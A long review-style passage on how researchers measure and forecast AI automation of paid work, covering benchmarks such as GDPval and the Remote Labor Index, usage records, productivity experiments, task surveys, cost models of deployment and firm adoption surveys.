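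Projects with many parts, like tasks with many steps, give a model more chances to fail. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of the AI products they examined, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies, such as a house that looks different in two views, in 15%. A product can have several of these faults, and one serious fault is enough for a client to reject it.

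Neither score therefore measures the share of work AI can automate. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in a single prompt, and in a side experiment Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or conversations with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI reached top scores on such tests, workers would shift towards delegating and checking, much as programmers have, and AI would not have taken over whole jobs.

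Neither GDPval nor a benchmark built from freelance projects would cover invoice matching, a short task that clerks repeat thousands of times. They usually do it inside the firm's own software, with suppliers' bank details on the page. No freelancer would sell it as a project, and GDPval's reviewers screened out tasks that seemed to take only about five minutes.

The tests are also too small to track progress in a single occupation. The first GDPval scores use five tasks per occupation. Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The index has about ten projects per category of work, so one more success raises a typical category's score by about ten percentage points.

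The two tests give forecasters a repeated measurement of remote office work, which Erdil could not find in March 2025. Their results also support his warning about extrapolating in a straight line. By February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% in October to 4.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6. A straight line through those two scores would have predicted between 6% and 7% in July, but Fable 5 scored more than twice that.

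The jump came partly from changes in the test set-up as well as from better models. In the first round, agents had at most an hour and $30 per project. In July, they had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with more professional software and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Some of these changes were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under 4%, so the set-up can't explain the whole rise. But the score table in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* includes no older model rerun under the July conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models.

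### Records of use

AI companies have a different kind of evidence, the conversations people have with their models. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic began publishing in February 2025, uses a language model to match anonymised Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. The first edition covered about a million conversations, about 37% of which concerned computing and mathematical work. In roughly 36% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks.

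Such records show which tasks people choose to try with AI. They can also track changes from month to month, which exposure scores mostly can't. Patwardhan and colleagues regard measures of adoption and usage as lagging indicators, because a working technology can take years or decades to spread. This lag is less of a drawback for forecasting deployment, since the forecast is of usage itself.

The weakness of transcripts is that they don't show what happened to the answer afterward. If a clerk asks Claude to match a batch of invoices, the transcript contains the matches but doesn't show whether the clerk paid the invoices, corrected half of the matches, or threw them all away and started again by hand. Three failed attempts at the same batch can also produce more transcripts than one success.

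Anthropic's use of the term "automation" can mislead. The first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index classed 43% of conversations as automation, meaning that the user handed over the task with little back and forth. This describes how people made the request, not whether they could use the result without further work. Later editions added Claude's estimate of whether it had completed the task, but Claude had only the transcript and couldn't see what happened when the work was used.

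The records also don't show the total amount of each kind of work, done with or without AI. Ten thousand conversations about invoices could cover a tenth of a country's invoice matching or a tiny fraction of it, and the number can grow just because Anthropic has more customers. People also tend to bring the model tasks they expect it to handle, so a high success rate in conversations would overstate how well it would do on all the invoices a department receives.

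### Why the gap persists

Firms probably have much of the missing information already. Accounting software can log each match that a clerk overrides, and researchers could use these logs to work out how often a model fails and how long the repairs take. But invoices contain prices and account numbers, and few firms gain anything by publishing their error rates. Test designers also withhold data. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that models can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from studying which of those projects the models fail.

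Even with access to the work, it is hard to write down what makes it good. The Remote Labor Index first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a product could satisfy the list and still fall short of professional standards. Experts who graded the same GDPval outputs agreed 71% of the time. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted one project in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI products become more complex.

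Expert grading also takes a lot of time. A comparison in GDPval took more than an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each attempt. If they graded every comparison separately, grading one model would take about 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. The Remote Labor Index takes less time, at 11 minutes per evaluation and roughly 140 hours per model, but 11 minutes is a short time to inspect work that took a professional 29 hours.

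An AI judge would solve the cost problem if it were reliable. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on older models, for which it matched the human pass rate of about 3%. But it passed far more of the newer models' projects than people did, 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging these projects is hard. In one, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice that the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

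The Center's judge scored the older models accurately but overstated the newer models' scores by a factor of two or three, so a forecaster who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the rate of progress. If the judge had doubled every model's score, the trend would still have been usable.

The tasks themselves also change. Manning, in *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work*, gives the example of digital cameras, which made darkroom tasks unnecessary rather than automating them. If suppliers' and customers' systems begin to settle orders directly, there may be no invoices left to match, and a long record of success at matching them would be of little use. O*NET has had twelve updates since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks, and each change makes it a little harder to compare scores over time.

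Developers release models faster than people can grade them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Brand and Burnham explain that this version of the test uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, so it doesn't measure their success rate against human professionals.

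Tests are easier to keep current with new models when a program can check the outcomes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* already covers GPT-6 Astra, which passes 42.6% of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, which passes 43.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the best result at 45.9%. But the test has only 122 public tasks across 55 sub-industries, about two for each. Requiring an outcome that a program can check also tends to exclude work like writing a letter to an angry customer.

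### Proposals for better measurement

Manning argued for tests in which AI systems do workers' tasks by themselves, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are now roughly such tests. Brand and Burnham say the next step is to test more complete pieces of work in the disorder of a real workplace. APEX-Agents partly does this by adding duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects to the folders the model has to search. A realistic test for the accounts department would include a supplier who sends the same invoice twice and a purchase order that someone changed by telephone.

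Manning also proposes much larger productivity experiments, in which researchers give AI to a random half of the workers and measure how much faster or better they work than the others. One such study found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task in 55.8% less time. Most of these studies cover one occupation and a few tasks, and they test the models available at the time. Covering a representative sample of the economy would cost far more. Two projects are steps towards a series of measurements that can be extended to newer models. Ali Merali's experiments gave professionals models of different strengths, and an MIT survey asked workers to judge AI output on tasks from their own occupations.

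A cheaper approach would be to compare firms that have a new model with firms still waiting for it. AI companies often give some customers access before others, so researchers could make this comparison with their cooperation. Manning suggests this as a way to measure effects on whole teams and on the demand for labour, which tests of isolated tasks miss. The comparison would be fair only if early access were given out nearly at random. A developer may well choose the customers who are most eager or best prepared, and their gains would overstate what an ordinary firm could expect. The time before everyone has access may also be too short for an accounts department to reorganise its work.

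Lund and colleagues want researchers to update exposure scores regularly, publish them in numbered versions and check them against what happens later. They also want workers to take part in the measurement. Clerks, for example, would know about orders changed by telephone, which no O*NET task description mentions.

Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. Whenever test designers give agents more time or better tools, they could rerun one old model under the new conditions to separate progress in models from progress in the set-up. They could also ask evaluators who reject a product how long it would take to repair. The automation rate counts an AI floor plan that needs ten minutes of corrections as a failure, just like one that an architect would have to redraw from scratch, but only the first would save the architect time.

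## Studies that relate better models to paid work

Repeating a test on each new model measures how much models have improved, but not what an employer gains by switching to a better one. Measuring that gain requires giving workers models of different strengths and comparing the results. Two experiments at Yale did this. A survey at MIT covered far more occupations by asking workers to judge what models produce without human help. All three studies estimate how fast results on paid work change as models improve.

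### Translators

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, hired 300 professional translators through the online marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, for a total of 1,800 tasks. Everyone translated the first text without AI, as a measure of skill. For the other five, the study randomly assigned translators to work alone or with one of 13 language models, so the better translators could not pick the better models.

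The translators earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation with an average grade of at least 6 out of 7. Three experienced translators graded the translations and could earn a bonus for giving grades close to one another's.

Translators without a model took ten minutes per text, and those with any model took just under seven. Among translators with a model, each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. It also raised earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, by 16.1%.

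These averages combine very different results for slower and faster translators. Ten times the compute cut the time by 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median on the first text, but by only 4.9% for the faster ones. An agency that employs fast translators would therefore gain much less than the average from a better model.

Translation is also close to the best case for a language model, because the whole task is text and the model can produce a complete draft.

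### Consultants, analysts and managers

The second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), used harder tasks. Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them through the research platform Prolific. Participants needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and about 90% of applicants failed a screening survey. The nine tasks, three for each profession, took about 26 minutes each on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on textile manufacturing in Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund.

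Participants again worked alone or with one of 13 models. They earned $15 per task, or $30 if a grader with more than five years in the profession rated their work at least 5 out of 7.

Merali reports that access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. He gets this figure by dividing the 56-cent increase by 69 cents, the regression's estimate for a single baseline task. Measured against the control group's overall average of 98 cents, the increase is 57%. Average time per task fell by only about 6%, which could easily be chance. Average earnings per minute rose much more because the quickest people dominate that average. Someone who hands in a passable answer after 5 minutes earns $3 a minute, ten times as much as someone who takes 50.

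The main result is that tasks took 8% less time for each year later that the model was released. The regression behind this estimate treats people who had no AI, about a third of the observations, as if they had used a model from November 2022. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having any model rather than a newer one.

When Merali excluded people who worked without AI and used training compute instead of release date, a tenfold increase in compute cut task time by an estimated 5.9%, about half the effect found among translators. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 16% cut to a 6% increase, so the true effect could be zero.

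He also compared tasks that mostly involve analysis and writing with agentic tasks, which require several steps with outside tools. One agentic task, for example, might be to build a project schedule in a spreadsheet and email it. Access to a model raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks but by only $0.34 on agentic tasks, and the agentic gain could be due to chance.

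It is less clear that agentic tasks also improved more slowly. In the basic regressions, task time fell by 4.8% a year for agentic tasks and 10.7% for the others. After controlling for participants' background and skills, the figures are 9.6% and 10.5%, so most of the gap disappears. The low gain on agentic tasks also partly reflects the test setup, because participants had only a text chat window with very limited tools, while several of the models could do more in other products.

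### How much of the gain comes from compute

Newer models usually have both more training compute and better algorithms. A forecaster who expects growth in compute to slow would like to know how much each contributes, and Merali tries to separate them by subtraction:

- The release-date regression gives a fall in log task time of 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year.
- Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year, or 0.79 of a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase lowers log task time by 0.0608, so compute accounts for about 0.048 a year.
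- The remaining 0.035 counts as algorithmic progress.

On this basis, compute accounts for 58% of the gain and algorithms for 42%, as in the paper's discussion. The abstract gives 56% and 44%, but the difference hardly matters because the confidence interval for the compute effect allows a compute share anywhere from below zero to well over 100%.

The method is also biased toward compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer and so tend to have better algorithms, which means that a regression on compute alone counts some of the algorithms' effect as an effect of compute. Subtracting that inflated figure from the total leaves too little for algorithms. The usual remedy is to put compute and release date into the same regression. The paper says it will do this but calculates its split by subtraction. Even a regression with both variables would struggle to separate their effects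 using 13 models, because compute and release date rise together.

### Better models, but not better finished work

For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had graders score answers that 11 of the models produced without human help. Scores rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged above 6 out of 7, while people working alone averaged 3.5.

People working with a model scored 4.3 on average, regardless of which model they used. The estimated slope was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute. The data are noisy, but the upper end of the confidence interval is about 0.27, well below the slope of 0.51 for models working alone. People improved on the drafts of weak models, but those using the strongest models submitted worse work than the model would have produced alone.

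Merali suggests that people work up to a fixed standard and then stop. If so, they gave up money, because pasting in a strong model's answer would usually have earned the bonus in much less time. Some may not have trusted the model's answer, or may not have realised it was better than their own. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The result doesn't hold for translation, where grades rose with compute, perhaps because a translator can check a draft against the original sentence by sentence. Grades in the second experiment also rose with model release date, by 0.38 points a year on analysis and writing. But this regression again includes the people without AI, so the difference between having a model and not having one could account for most of the trend.

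The same improvement in a model can raise its own test scores and the results of people working with it at quite different rates. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score what the model does alone. If clerks check every invoice match and override some of the correct ones, the accounts department will gain less from a better model than its test score suggests, until the firm changes who makes the final decision.

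### A survey of thousands of tasks

Nine tasks are too few to represent an economy. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more, though it measures only the models' unaided output. The July 2026 version of its survey, run by the research group MIT FutureTech, has 60,845 ratings of 41 models on 6,648 tasks from O*NET.

The team had GPT-4 pick out the O*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into specific scenarios of up to about 150 words, and the models answered in at most 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation read five answers to one scenario, without knowing that AI had written them. They estimated how long the work would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9 from a hypothetical manager's point of view. A rating of 7 or more means the manager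 would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

By this measure, the models succeeded 60% of the time. The rate was 50% for legal work and 64% for office and administrative support, the group that includes accounts clerks.

Mertens and colleagues then related success to the length of the task and the model's release date. For the best models of each quarter they fitted

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.438 + 0.411\,R - 0.308\,\log_{10}T$$

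Here *p* is the probability of success, *R* the model's release date in years since January 2023, and *T* the time a person would need, in minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50%. Each year of progress adds 0.411 to the log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. A task that takes ten times as long lowers the log-odds by 0.308. The formula gives these success rates:

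| Time a person needs | Model from May 2024 | Model from July 2025 | Model from January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 67% | 76% | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 70% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 54% | 65% | 92% |
| 40 hours | 49% | 60% | 91% |

Models' success falls surprisingly little as tasks get longer. In May 2024, a model did almost as well on tasks that take a week as on tasks that take an hour and a half. Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models had their biggest advantage over smaller models of the same age on short tasks.

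### Sudden or gradual automation

The survey's title refers to two ways automation could arrive. If success drops steeply as tasks get longer, improving models will go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a given length in a short time, like a wave breaking over the people who do them. If success depends little on length, it will rise gradually on tasks of all lengths at once. An article from MIT's business school, Sloan, quotes a description of the second pattern as water “rising around everyone, step by step.”

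If models became able to handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate within one year, their success rate on a task they had completed 50% of the time would rise to 57% with the survey's overall slope of −0.27. It would rise to 75% with a slope four times as steep, which the research organisation METR found on software and research tasks.

Flat curves of success rate against task length also make some measures of progress look extreme. In the survey, the length of task that models can handle at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, because when the curve is nearly flat, even a slight rise in success rates greatly increases that length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

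If AI improves gradually at each task, like a rising tide, an accounts clerk would get several years' warning. But a flat average curve doesn't show that any single task improves gradually, because averaging smooths out jumps, as it does on benchmarks. The team found similarly flat curves for individual models and within most groups of occupations, which partly answers this worry, but each of those curves still averages over many tasks. Each of the five models answered each scenario only once, so the data are too sparse to trace a single task from failure to success.

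Rating errors could also flatten the curve. The team showed that mistaken estimates of task length are unlikely to explain the flatness, since the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5. Mistaken verdicts are harder to rule out. If raters give the wrong verdict one time in five, a true success rate of 90% would be measured as 74%, and a true rate of 10% as 26%. GDPval's expert graders disagreed often enough that errors on this scale are quite possible.

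It is also odd that a 150-word scenario with an answer of under 700 words can represent a week of work. Some raters may have estimated the time for the full job but judged only the written answer, which would make long tasks look easier than they are.

### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will succeed at most of the surveyed tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

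The trend runs from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and the projection extends it over a period more than three times as long. The projection also depends heavily on the choice of a logistic curve, which has to approach 100% eventually. The team got similar results with one alternative formula, but that curve has to approach 100% too. If 15% of the scenarios need a judgement that models go on getting wrong, success would level off at 85%, and the data so far, mostly between 50% and 75%, could hardly reveal it. If raters do get one verdict in five wrong, even a perfect model could score only 80%.

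The survey's bar for success also seems low. For a task of median length (2.75 hours), its regressions estimate a success rate of about 52% for smaller models from before 2025 (GPT-4o mini down to Llama 2 7B). The estimate for larger models from 2025 is about 66%. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects. Those projects differ a lot from the survey's scenarios, but a test that weak models pass about half the time probably measures something well short of finished professional work.

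Much of the difference must come from the survey's scenarios, because GPT-5 discarded any that needed outside information or output other than text. A scenario about invoices could describe a mismatch between an order and a bill and ask how to resolve it. At work, a clerk first has to find the mismatch in the firm's software and may then be unable to reach the supplier. Brand and Burnham expect progress on similarly self-contained benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, which seems reasonable, but a 94% success rate on the survey's scenarios would not mean that AI does 94% of the work.

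Researchers can at least check the projection before 2030. The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, and the formula predicts an 80% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks for a model released in October 2026. Running current models through the same scenarios would show whether their results still match the projection.

### From tasks AI partly does to the rest

All three studies find improvement on tasks where models already help, and on average it looks gradual. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that the best models' results on GDPval improved roughly linearly over time. This supports Erdil's advice to extrapolate for such tasks, at least over a year or two.

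Over longer periods, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. At 8% a year, the time a consultant with AI needs for a task would halve in a little over eight years. Merali uses this figure to estimate a 20% gain in US productivity over a decade. If the MIT trend continues, models will do most surveyed tasks acceptably without human edits by 2030. The forecasts are compatible because one concerns people who use AI and the other concerns AI alone. But a firm estimating how many consultants it will need in 2030 would get very different answers from them.

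Neither slope can easily be extended to the work the studies left out. GPT-4 removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks before the survey began, and Merali chose tasks that people could plausibly do with a chatbot. A forecaster needs a starting point as well as a rate, so the average rate of improvement on the remaining tasks is little help in predicting progress on tasks where models still score zero.

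If a model fails all 200 attempts at a task, its true success rate might be one in 200 or one in a million, and the test result doesn't show which. If the log-odds of success rose at the survey's pace, the model would reach 50% in about 13 years in the first case and about 34 in the second.

The survey's rate of improvement may not apply to other tests either. At that rate, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would have reached only 3.4% by July 2026, but it reached 15.8%. A change in the test set-up explains part of the difference, though a forecaster would have had to predict that change too.

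## Why an ability to do a task is not yet deployment

A forecaster who knew exactly what models will be able to do in 2030 would still not know which firms will use them. Before an accounts department lets a model process its invoices, it has to pay someone to connect the model to its software, and it has to decide who is responsible if a supplier is paid twice. Benchmarks don't measure these obstacles, which can keep people doing a task for years after a model becomes able to do it.

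### When automation pays

Suppose a clerk costs a firm $30 an hour and takes four minutes to match an invoice, so each match costs $2.00. A model does the match for 5 cents. The clerk then spends a minute checking the answer, which costs 50 cents. One invoice in 200 still goes through with a mistake that costs $40 on average, or 20 cents per invoice. The firm saves the remaining $1.25 per invoice. If connecting and testing the model costs $50,000, the firm breaks even after 40,000 invoices. A company with 400,000 invoices a year reaches that number in about five weeks, while one with 5,000 needs eight years.

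In general, automation pays when

$$n\,(h - m - c - e) > F$$

where *n* is the number of times the firm will do the task before it has to replace the system, *h* the cost of a person doing it, *m* the cost of running the model, *c* the cost of checking, *e* the expected cost of the remaining errors, and *F* the fixed cost of adapting the model to the firm.

Cheaper computing hardly matters in this example, since halving *m* saves 2.5 cents per invoice. If the model became reliable enough for the clerk to check only one match in ten, with no more errors getting through, the firm would save another 45 cents. A forecast of deployment must therefore account for *F*, *c* and *e*, which are much harder to estimate than the price of running a model.

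### Cost estimates for computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues made an early estimate of which tasks are worth automating with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Some of them summarise it in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. They found 414 O\*NET tasks that computer vision could take over in some way, and asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would have to be. They then used scaling laws to estimate the cost of building a system that accurate. They counted a task as worth automating if the system would cost the firm less than what it pays workers to do the task.

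One paper's example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's work, so a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery might save enough to justify the same system.

At 2022 costs, firms could profitably automate 23% of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own vision work. If providers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share would rise to as much as 88%. The 23% is best treated as a historical estimate because it uses wages and system costs from 2022.

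Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms automate part of a task. A firm chooses the accuracy *a* that minimises its total cost:

$$C = \left[1 - \delta\, r(a)\right] w\,\tau\,Y + \kappa(a, Y)$$

The firm has to make *Y* decisions, and each takes a worker time *τ* at wage *w*. A fraction *δ* of that time is visual work, and the system saves a share *r*(*a*) of the visual work. The last term, *κ*, is the cost of building and running the system.

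The scaling law enters through *κ*. The team ran fine-tuning experiments, which train an existing vision model further on a specific task, and measured how accuracy depends on the amount of data, the number of training steps and model size. Each has diminishing returns, so the cost rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%.

Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for *r*(*a*). Experiments in the 1950s found that the time people take to choose between options rises in proportion to the entropy of the choice. If a radiologist has to pick one of 16 equally likely findings, the entropy is four bits. A system that narrows the list to four leaves two bits, so by this rule it halves the time the radiologist needs to choose.

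A firm might automate only part of the work that AI could do. Suppose a task costs $100,000 a year in wages, and 60% of it is visual. A system that saves 70% of the visual work and costs $10,000 a year would save the firm $32,000 after its cost. A near-perfect system that saves all of the visual work but costs $50,000 a year would save only $10,000.

| | No AI | Cheaper system | Near-perfect system |
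|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $100,000 | $58,000 | $40,000 |
| Total if one firm pays for the system | $100,000 | $68,000 | $90,000 |
| Total if ten firms share the cost | $100,000 | $59,000 | $45,000 |

A single firm does best by automating only part of the visual work, although automating all of it is possible and would still be better than using no AI. When ten firms share the cost, the near-perfect system becomes the cheapest option.

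Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to estimate the accuracy each task requires. They found that it is worthwhile for a single firm to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for exposed tasks, mostly by automating tasks partially. The share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy.

The fall from 23% to 11% must come from new estimates of costs and accuracy or from how the two studies count savings, because allowing partial automation only adds ways to save. It doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. The model keeps wages and the list of tasks fixed, and has no term for reorganising work around the new system.

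The other successor adds a timeline. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, take training and running costs from a fine-tuning scaling law, match their model to US data for 2023, and let computing prices go on falling. They project that 23% of firms, with 60% of employment, will have automated some work with computer vision by 2035. (The match with the older 23%, which was a share of pay, is a coincidence.)

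According to an earlier abstract by Lashkari and colleagues, the 60% is the share of workers employed by adopting firms, so it includes workers whose jobs don't change. In that version, real output rises by only about 7% by 2075.

### Why language models lack such an estimate

These studies use a scaling law to forecast deployment, which isn't possible with the pretraining laws. The method works for vision because a vision task breaks down into classification decisions with a countable number of categories and a measurable accuracy. Vision systems have also been in use long enough to provide good data on costs. Brookings gives this as a reason for starting with vision, since the economics of deploying language models were still poorly understood.

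No comparable set of fine-tuning experiments seems to exist across the paid tasks that language models do. It is also unclear what such experiments would measure, because much written work has no simple measure of accuracy.

Li and colleagues expect their results to carry over to language models, because these also have diminishing returns. The general shape probably does carry over, but the numbers may be very different. A vision system for one bakery needs its own labelled pictures and training run, whereas a language model's developer spreads the training cost over all its customers, and a firm can often adapt the model with written instructions. That is closer to the case in which providers sell to a whole industry than to the bakery. The firm's remaining costs are mostly integration and checking, and nobody has a scaling law for these.

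### Tasks within the time horizon that people still do

In 2025, when METR measured a 50% time horizon of about an hour for the best models, Epoch AI asked in an essay why people still wrote their own emails, even though most emails take far less than an hour to write.

This is partly because METR measured the horizon mostly on software tasks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the typical task takes a person under two minutes. People succeed at about 73% of these tasks, while the best systems of the time succeeded at a little over 40%. Measuring the horizon on chess would have erred in the other direction, since by one rough calculation the computers of the early 1990s already had a horizon of hours or days.

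Reliability shortens the horizon as well. METR's best model had a horizon of an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The odds of success went up fourfold (from 1:1 to 4:1) as the tasks became four times shorter. If that pattern holds at higher success rates, the horizons are:

| Required success rate | Model with a one-hour horizon | Model with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 16 hours |
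| 80% | 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |

The bottom rows are uncertain because METR had little good data on success rates that high. People also fail at long tasks. METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long ones, though some lacked the right expertise or gave up early because of how METR paid them. Still, a long headline horizon is not enough reason for a firm that needs 99% reliability to expect much from a model.

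The essay's remaining explanation is that real tasks are bundled together and depend on shared context. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or what the two people said on the phone last week. It is easy to give the model access to a calendar, but giving it the phone call would mean recording everyday conversations, which raises privacy problems. Similarly, AI that could do every one-second task would not be able to do every job, because splitting a job into seconds removes the context that each piece depends on.

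Much of this context comes from the other tasks in a job. The clerk who matches invoices, for example, also answers suppliers' calls. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the exposed tasks, because the remaining tasks may expand or new ones may be added. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, finds it plausible that most tasks within a job are complements, so that doing one badly lowers the value of the others. If so, a firm that automates invoice matching can't simply cut the clerk's hours in proportion.

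### Gains lost between code and released software

Software developers leave records at every stage of their work, so researchers can measure how much of a gain at one stage carries over to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers before and after they adopted AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appear not to use AI today may use it privately.

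| Measure of output | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people. An agent can write a pull request by itself, but a person has to review it before it goes into the product.

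The elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is estimated at 0.25, so more of one makes up for very little of the other. If a stage of the work depended equally on both, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise its output by only about 26%.

Even the extra releases may not reach users. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown on most of the four marketplaces in the study, sharply on Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

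Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, so some may have done so just as they were about to write more code anyway. The team matched developers on 12 weeks of earlier activity and found no such jump when developers adopted coding tools without AI. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the gain. Still, a forecast of finished software based on coding activity would have overestimated its growth by a factor of six.

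### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. The share that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Averaged over six recent surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

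Figures from different years are hard to compare because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about any business function, which gives much higher figures. Following an executive order, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026, with a note that this was formerly called AI. Nobody knows yet how the new term affects the answers.

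Other surveys find far more use. In Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers surveyed in and around New York had used AI in the previous six months. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% among 2,473 small businesses, but these are not typical because all of them had gone through a Goldman Sachs training programme.

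The surveys agree more closely on how limited this use is. At the New York firms that use AI, the median share of workers using it is 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing. Only 15% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully built AI into their core operations. Nine in ten executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years.

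New York firms that don't use AI rarely gave cost as the reason. About half said their kind of work doesn't lend itself to AI, and more than a third worried about privacy or security. This may not be strong evidence against the cost models, because most firms have bought little more than chatbot subscriptions, which are cheap. The low price may also explain why the smallest firms in the Census data use AI about as much as firms with 20 employees, which large fixed costs would prevent. Those fixed costs probably come later, when a firm wants the model to do the work inside its own systems. One New York firm already uses AI for its accounts payable and receivable, with a person overseeing it.

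### From 0.7% to 20%

The assumption a forecaster makes about costs can matter more than anything about the models. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise US productivity in ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The calculation goes like this:

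1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, an exposure estimate based on *GPTs are GPTs*.
2. Firms can profitably use it for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average from early studies of call centres and writing.
4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost, so the total cost of the tasks falls by 15.4%.
5. The gain is 4.6% of 15.4%, or 0.7%.

In the published paper, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over the decade. He lowers the estimate to under 0.53% because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success.

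Merali uses the same framework and gets about 20%. He makes three changes, which build up as follows:

| Assumption | Gain in ten years | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% | |
| All exposed tasks are profitable to automate | 3.1% | 4.3 |
| AI makes workers 81% more productive, instead of saving 27% | 9.2% | 3.0 |
| Models improve for five years, which raises the 81% to 175% | 19.9% | 2.2 |

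The largest single factor comes from dropping the 23%. Steady improvement in models, the main subject of Merali's paper, contributes the smallest.

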